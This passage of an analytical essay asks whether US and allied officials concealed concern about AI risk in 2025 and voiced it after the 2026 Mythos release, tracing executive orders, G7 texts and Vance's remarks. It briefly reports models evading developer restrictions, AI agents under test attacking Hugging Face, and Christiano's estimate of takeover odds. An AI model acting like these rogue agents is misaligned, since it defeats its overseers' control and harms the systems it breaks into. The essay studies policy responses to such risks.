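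Members of Congress also spoke up at a House committee hearing on AI and China on 25 June 2025, eight days after the G7 leaders issued their statement on prosperity. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, asked a witness named Mark Beall whether any country, "including our own", might lose control of an advanced system that everyone else would then have to face. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, told Beall that the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many on the committee, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*.

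### Counting members of Congress

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, the French think-tank director who gave the figure of 40 members of Congress discussing AGI or loss of control, writes in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) that the number was a handful in early 2023 and has doubled roughly every 5.5 months.

Those figures can't all be right. About 42 months passed between early 2023 and mid-2026, enough for seven to eight doublings at that rate, or about 200-fold growth. Five members would have become 1,000, but Congress has 535. Going from 5 to 40 takes three doublings, so the doubling time over 42 months would be about 14 months. If the handful was three members, the doubling time would be about 11 months.

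Three doublings at 5.5 months each take 16.5 months, so if they ended in mid-2026, they began in early 2025. The rate would fit if Segerie's starting date is two years too early, or if the number hardly rose until 2025 and then grew quickly. In either case, most of the growth would have come after Vance's speech in Paris, when politicians were supposedly falling silent. This is only a reconstruction. The monthly figures would show whether it is right, and how much of the growth came in 2026, when dramatic news about AI gave members new reasons to speak. Segerie admits in a footnote that the trend is less solid than the one researchers have measured in AI's abilities.

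The count comes from a tracker kept by the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group in Washington. Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* identifies the group's president of government affairs as Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official. Beall was the witness Tokuda and Johnson were responding to in June 2025. As an advocacy group, the network has an interest in showing that concern is spreading, and its count may include some remarks that Beall prompted. The remarks are public, so this doesn't make the count wrong, but a member who answers a witness politely may not raise the subject again.

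Politicians can also discuss AGI without fearing it. At the June hearing, the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi played a scene from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight machines that have escaped human control. He then warned that China was trying to dominate AGI and would use it to "surveil and suppress us" (U.S. Congress, 2025). Segerie grades policymakers from 0, for those who know that serious people see a big problem, to 3, for champions who push for safety even when it does them some harm. The public remarks of the 40 rate only 0 or 1, and Segerie counts roughly three champions in Congress.

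A rival survey, *What Washington Says About AGI*, finds only about 20 members who take AGI seriously. They include two Republicans, Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie, whose concern is losing a race to China. The two totals don't necessarily conflict, since a member can mention AGI once without taking it seriously.

NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* found that members' views on AI now largely follow party lines, with Democrats generally wanting more guardrails and Republicans mostly preferring a hands-off approach. Yet the members who talk about AGI or loss of control are almost evenly split between the parties. Segerie elsewhere puts their number at 39, with 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats. Republicans in Congress seem to have been more willing to talk about powerful AI than to support rules for it. Pressure from the White House could explain the difference,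 but so could a sincere dislike of regulation.

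## What the return of safety concern in 2026 shows

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software that the company let only about 50 other companies use it. Within weeks the American government was arranging to test more companies' models before release. Platformer called such testing a Biden-era idea that Trump's officials had once mocked. Any official who had hidden a fear of AI in 2025 now had a much better opportunity to voice it.

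How officials used that opportunity is the closest thing we have to a test of whether they had been hiding their concern. If they worried only about hacking and cited Mythos as the reason, they had probably learned something new. If the people who had played down safety in 2025 now raised many dangers, including some unrelated to Mythos, it would seem more likely that they had been holding back.

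### From Mythos to an executive order

The White House first tried to control who could use Mythos. It opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to about 120 companies, while the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence, used the model to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products. The administration was also in court defending its decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had applied the label after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Platformer described the official mood as "something that resembles a mild panic".

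In early May The New York Times reported that the administration was discussing a working group of officials and technology executives, which might propose a formal government review of new models. The officials who described the plan declined to be named. On 5 May CAISI, the American testing centre, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), the centre could evaluate models before and after release, and companies could supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

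Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this "a sharp change" of approach. The change was smaller at CAISI, which already had similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, dating from August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the centre had renegotiated both agreements to suit Trump's priorities. The government was adding three companies to a programme it had kept going throughout 2025.

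Trump was due to sign an executive order on advanced AI on 21 May, and the White House had invited AI executives to watch. He called it off after a night of lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Sacks, who had recently left his post as the president's AI adviser for a seat on a council of science advisers, reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead over China (Binary Breakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*).

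Twelve days later he signed a nearly identical order. The main change Lennett identifies is that companies would give the government up to 30 days of early access to a model instead of up to 90.

The delay suggests that arguing for AI safety was still risky in Washington after Mythos. An official who had supported the May draft could see the president's friends call it a doomer project and get it cancelled overnight. She might have felt free to talk about hackers that month, but had little reason to think she could safely talk about human extinction.

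### A narrow order

Trump wrote in his order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that advanced AI made the country stronger but introduced "new national security considerations". He told several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to these models before releasing them to other trusted partners.

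Some officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines. Trump ruled out that approach, writing that nothing in this part of the order authorised compulsory licensing or clearance of new models.

The word "safety" doesn't appear in the order, and "risk" appears once, in "insider-risk", the danger that a trusted employee will steal or leak something. Trump described only threats from hostile people, such as foreign adversaries who steal technology and criminals who use AI to break into computers. He didn't mention pathogens, chemical weapons or models that act against their developers' wishes.

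Trump's Action Plan of July 2025 had covered both kinds of weapon and research into controlling AI systems. His 2026 order named fewer dangers, even though officials had supposedly gone quiet about their concern in 2025 and begun voicing it again in 2026. An order on one subject needn't repeat a broader plan, but this one doesn't read as if officials were finally expressing a fear they had long hidden.

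The choice of agencies also suggests a specific worry about hacking. Trump gave the main tasks to the Treasury, the NSA and the agency that protects civilian networks and critical infrastructure. He left out CAISI, which had been testing models for a wider range of dangers since Biden's presidency. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that CAISI had to take down its announcement of the May agreements while the White House worked out the order. If the administration had been hiding a general fear of AI, one would expect CAISI, the office that knew most about it, to gain influence once hiding became unnecessary. But the White House had also removed a CAISI director over his ties to Anthropic, so its treatment of the centre may be weak evidence of which dangers it feared.

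*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) gives a broader account of the administration's motives. Klare, who writes about arms control, considers the order together with a national security memorandum of 6 June, in which Trump required security agencies to test their AI systems rigorously and barred them from using AI for unlawful surveillance. He lists among the causes Mythos, the quarrel with Anthropic, and "evidence of rogue behavior", meaning models that got round their developers' restrictions.

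If Klare is right, officials were reacting partly to a danger they left out of the order, so the public text doesn't show all of their concern. However, he doesn't quote an official who says so. The benchmark is also classified, so outsiders can't see how worried the government's own testers are.

### What the G7 ministers added

The digital ministers of the G7 met in Paris on 29 May, between Trump's cancelled ceremony and his signing of the order. Segerie, the French think-tank director, later complained that their declaration left out loss of control, but welcomed its inclusion of cyber-attacks and weapons. The declaration (G7, 2026) supports both points. The ministers recognised that malicious actors might misuse AI for hacking and for "the development of chemical, biological, and radiological capabilities". They came closest to mentioning loss of control in saying that AI systems might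 introduce "certain risks" through "design flaws". On a generous reading, that phrase could include an AI system with the wrong aims, but it describes an ordinary bug at least as well.

The ministers called their section on these dangers "Promoting Secure AI" and used the word "safety" only when they wrote about children. Yet the British government's web page for the *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026) lists "AI safety" as the first of its four subjects, so whoever wrote the page evidently thought the phrase was still acceptable in the government.

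Child protection got more attention than weapons. France's digital minister, Anne Le Henanff, called it "an international priority". According to CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026), the main dispute with the United States was over energy, and the Americans accepted only a mention of how much electricity AI uses. CP24 doesn't report any argument about loss of control, so the ministers may have left the subject out of the deal because nobody proposed it.

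The mention of weapons is still a change from June 2025, when G7 leaders wrote about prosperity and did not mention that AI could help anyone make a pathogen. Mythos alarmed governments mainly as a hacking tool, and gave them less reason to reconsider biology. A minister who had worried about engineered pathogens all along, but kept quiet in 2025, might well have brought the subject back once Washington began to talk about danger.

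But the White House wrote about biological weapons in its own Action Plan five weeks after the 2025 summit, so other governments had little reason to think the subject would offend it. Ministers also write longer and more technical texts than leaders, and France chose different priorities from Canada's. These facts are enough to explain the new sentence without assuming any hidden fear.

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, in mid-June. The G7 Research Group reports that they agreed to share data and work towards common standards for assessing AI models. They also asked the G7's cyber experts to exchange more information "in light of the recent developments regarding frontier artificial intelligence models". Here too, the leaders linked their concern to new models and mainly to hacking.

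### China, the accord and the autumn

In late September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the dialogue would cover risks as well as benefits, and that each government would have a direct way to alert the other to serious incidents. The White House expected a meeting by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Biden's officials had held similar talks with China in 2024.

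On 29 September Trump announced an accord with leading AI companies and signed another executive order. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities, bring in outside auditors and set up independent committees to supervise the work, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

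Trump was still resisting restrictions. When he agreed to the alert channel with Xi, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). That autumn he vowed to oppose "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence (quoted in VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Such statements make it awkward for his own staff to ask for more than voluntary promises.

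In October Trump appointed the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that would coordinate federal policy. According to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the force would consult companies, consumers and religious organisations. It has 120 days, until about early February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Officials expected it to leave managing risk mainly to the industry, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Clayton himself used "risk" in the same sense as Vance had in Paris, saying that "the risk of not being first is high."

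The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, sounded more cautious. On 10 November he said that America and China expected to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that the two governments did not include this in any written statement. Anyone relying on official documents, which are most of the evidence for 2025, would have missed this sign of concern.

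On 3 December the White House set dates for carrying out the September accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have a board committee meet by 31 January 2027. They would also announce controls to monitor the "alignment of models" and ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

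This is much closer to loss of control than anything in the June order, because the danger is a model that breaks into a system nobody told it to enter. The officials also had a recent example from July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The White House had therefore begun to address part of the problem in technical language, about five months after the public saw it happen. But iDNES.cz reported that same month that Trump did not share experts' fears that AI could escape human control.

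### The same officials a year later

The table compares what Vance, Kratsios, Lutnick and British ministers said in 2025 and 2026. Where officials said little in 2026, it lists what their departments did.

| Official | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| JD Vance, vice president | Tells other governments to focus on opportunity; says he doesn't know whether America could pause if AI got out of control | Calls hacking the most obvious harmful use of frontier models; says a takeover by machines won't happen; warns about inequality |
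| Michael Kratsios, White House science office | Tells the UN that America totally rejects global governance of AI | Repeats this in Delhi in February, before Mythos |
| Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary | Says that standards will no longer limit innovators; tells CAISI to study cyber, biological and chemical risks | His department announces three testing agreements in May, then removes the announcement |
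| British ministers | Peter Kyle says that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic | Ministers promise £40 million in October for a unit to investigate rogue AI agents |

Vance is the most useful of them because he spoke about AI at length in both years. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reports that in mid-September 2026 he said Americans should not be scared and called AI companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse". In Paris, and earlier in the Senate, he had made almost the same argument about large companies.

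After the White House meeting on 29 September, Vance complained about "doomerism". IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026) reports him saying that Americans heard about AI and thought of Skynet, but that a takeover with killer robots and captured nuclear weapons was "just not gonna happen". He did think that careless developers could build products that hurt people, and that frontier models had a "remarkable ability to enable hackers". He favoured better cyber defence, competition and existing law on faulty products as remedies, and accepted that careful regulation could "make us safer".

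In October Vance told NBC that the risks were real but that developers had let loose a Frankenstein's monster and now wanted the state to help, according to 72news.ru's *Вэнс сравнил ажиотаж вокруг ИИ с пандемией коронавируса* (2026), a Russian report based on the news agency TASS. He used the image to argue about who should take responsibility, though it would also suit a warning about loss of control.

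By 2026 Vance had begun to worry about hacking too, but he had become more dismissive about loss of control. In May 2025 he had taken Douthat's question about AI getting out of hand seriously. If he secretly feared loss of control in 2025, he was hiding that fear more actively in 2026, when there was more evidence of the risk. This is possible, since he had anxious voters to calm before the November midterms. Skynet is also the easiest version of the fear to deny, because a person can think killer robots absurd and still worry about AI agents that break into computers.

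Vance did become gloomier about work. In Paris he had said that AI would never replace human beings. Around the start of December 2026 he said at Samford University that robots wouldn't take every job but could turn Americans into wage slaves in their own country, according to АиФ's *Вэнс*, another Russian report. He evidently felt free to alarm people about their wages, so it is less likely that he had to sound cheerful about AI in general.

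The evidence on Kratsios and Lutnick is weaker. Kratsios made his statement in Delhi two months before Mythos, so it can't show how he reacted to the model. Trump named Kratsios's office among those to be consulted on the new benchmark, but giving such advice was part of the office's job. Lutnick's department signed the May agreements and then hid the announcement, but neither decision shows what he personally feared.

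In Britain, Kyle left the technology department in September 2025, so different ministers approved the new unit. But he had publicly voiced concern throughout the supposed silence, so the new ministers were adding to that concern and had little to reveal.

The arrival of new officials doesn't explain the new concern very well. Some of the most cautious American language of 2026 came from Bessent, who had been in the cabinet since January 2025 but had not been one of its main voices on AI. Sacks, who had been, kept using the word "doomers" after he left his post and later joined Clayton's group as an outside participant. His departure may have helped the supporters of testing, but he still had enough influence to help stop the first draft of the order.

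### New evidence or an old fear

The officials who explained their renewed concern pointed to what AI models could now do. Trump wrote in June that his administration would keep working closely with industry as "these capabilities evolve". The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) supported his order by arguing that models could "autonomously identify previously unknown vulnerabilities" and carry out complex cyber operations with little human help. Vance also talked about what "we have seen" from recent models. No prominent member of the administration is known to have said he had been worried all along and kept it to himself.

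The absence of such claims is informative because Kuran would expect even some people who had never worried to say that they had. If those false claims were missing too, then having feared AI in 2025 probably still did nothing for a person's reputation in Trump's Washington.

An official who said she had been right to worry in 2025 would have implied that the president had been wrong, and Trump began the June order by praising his own removal of Biden's rules. By citing Mythos, she could support testing in 2026 without criticising the policy of 2025. Officials who had learned something and officials who had been hiding their concern would therefore both have cited Mythos, so their explanations are only weak evidence of learning.

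The change may also have begun before Mythos. In February, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told The New York Times, "The political winds have shifted in our direction," in a remark quoted by Klare. He gave AI's increasing capabilities as the main reason. Steinhauser campaigns for safeguards, so he had reason to sound as though he was winning. That same month the White House was trying to kill Utah's frontier AI bill, so even if its officials had become more worried, they weren't yet ready to let a state legislature act.

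Paul Christiano is a better candidate for concealed concern than any of the politicians. He headed safety at the American institute from 2024 to 2026, through its change of name. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents three public lectures he gave after leaving that job. He said that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip. He also said that an out-of-control swarm of AI models might try to overthrow a government the following year. Wiblin, a podcast host who has followed Christiano's work for more than a decade, had been frustrated that Christiano published so little in recent years.

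Christiano's case shows that someone inside the American government in 2025 probably had serious fears. It doesn't show that he hid them because of pressure from the White House, though he seems to have stayed quiet in government and spoken freely once he had left. Civil servants rarely publish their personal forecasts under any president, and Christiano was known as a specialist in alignment long before he took the job, so people already knew what he worried about. In the lectures he also relied heavily on recent evidence, including the attack on Hugging Face, which he thought had followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. He still advises the centre, so speaking out doesn't seem to have ended that connection.

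### Evidence and penalties changed together

Mythos is a poor natural experiment because it changed two things at once. It gave officials new evidence that AI was dangerous, and it made the subject more respectable by drawing in the NSA and the White House. An official who began to talk about AI-assisted hacking in May 2026 could have been responding to either change.

Looking at one danger at a time helps a little. The evidence on hacking grew, the penalty for mentioning it fell, and American officials talked about it constantly. The evidence on loss of control also grew, particularly after July, but the vice president was still mocking people who worried about it. American officials said very little about it openly, and wrote about models entering systems "in unexpected ways". They may have been unconvinced that the danger was serious, or convinced but cautious. In Britain, where ministers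 had never faced much of a penalty, the government responded to the same incidents by funding a unit to investigate rogue agents.

The comparison supports the theory of hidden concern slightly better than the officials' own explanations do, because it suggests that strong evidence was not enough to make American officials speak plainly. But it is weak evidence, because Britain and the United States differ in many other ways. For example, Britain has no AI company as large as OpenAI to protect, and its government had already built its reputation on testing.

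American officials may also have doubted that the new tolerance would last. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that the administration was willing to change its approach quickly if the president's views shifted again. An official who expected such a shift would have good reason to talk publicly only about hacking, a concern unlikely to become unpopular, and to mention any larger fear only in private. If many officials thought this way, their silence about loss of control in 2026 is no better evidence of what they believed than their silence in 2025.

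The administration's actions suggest more concern than its speeches do. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* reported in June that the White House was still arguing against regulation while intervening with one company after another, and that it had put export controls on Anthropic's latest models. But the government was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, so it may have had reasons other than safety for singling out that company's models.

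A cleaner test would compare people whose penalties for voicing concern changed with people whose penalties didn't. Democrats in Congress had little to fear from the White House in either year, so any change in what they said after Mythos should mostly reflect the new evidence. In November 2026 one of them, Yassamin Ansari, called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Republicans saw the same evidence, but their political risk in mentioning danger also fell, at least for hacking. If Republicans began to speak up much faster than Democrats did, the difference would roughly measure how much they had been holding back. The AI Policy Network already tracks public remarks by members of Congress, and its records could support this comparison if it sorted them by party, month and the danger described.
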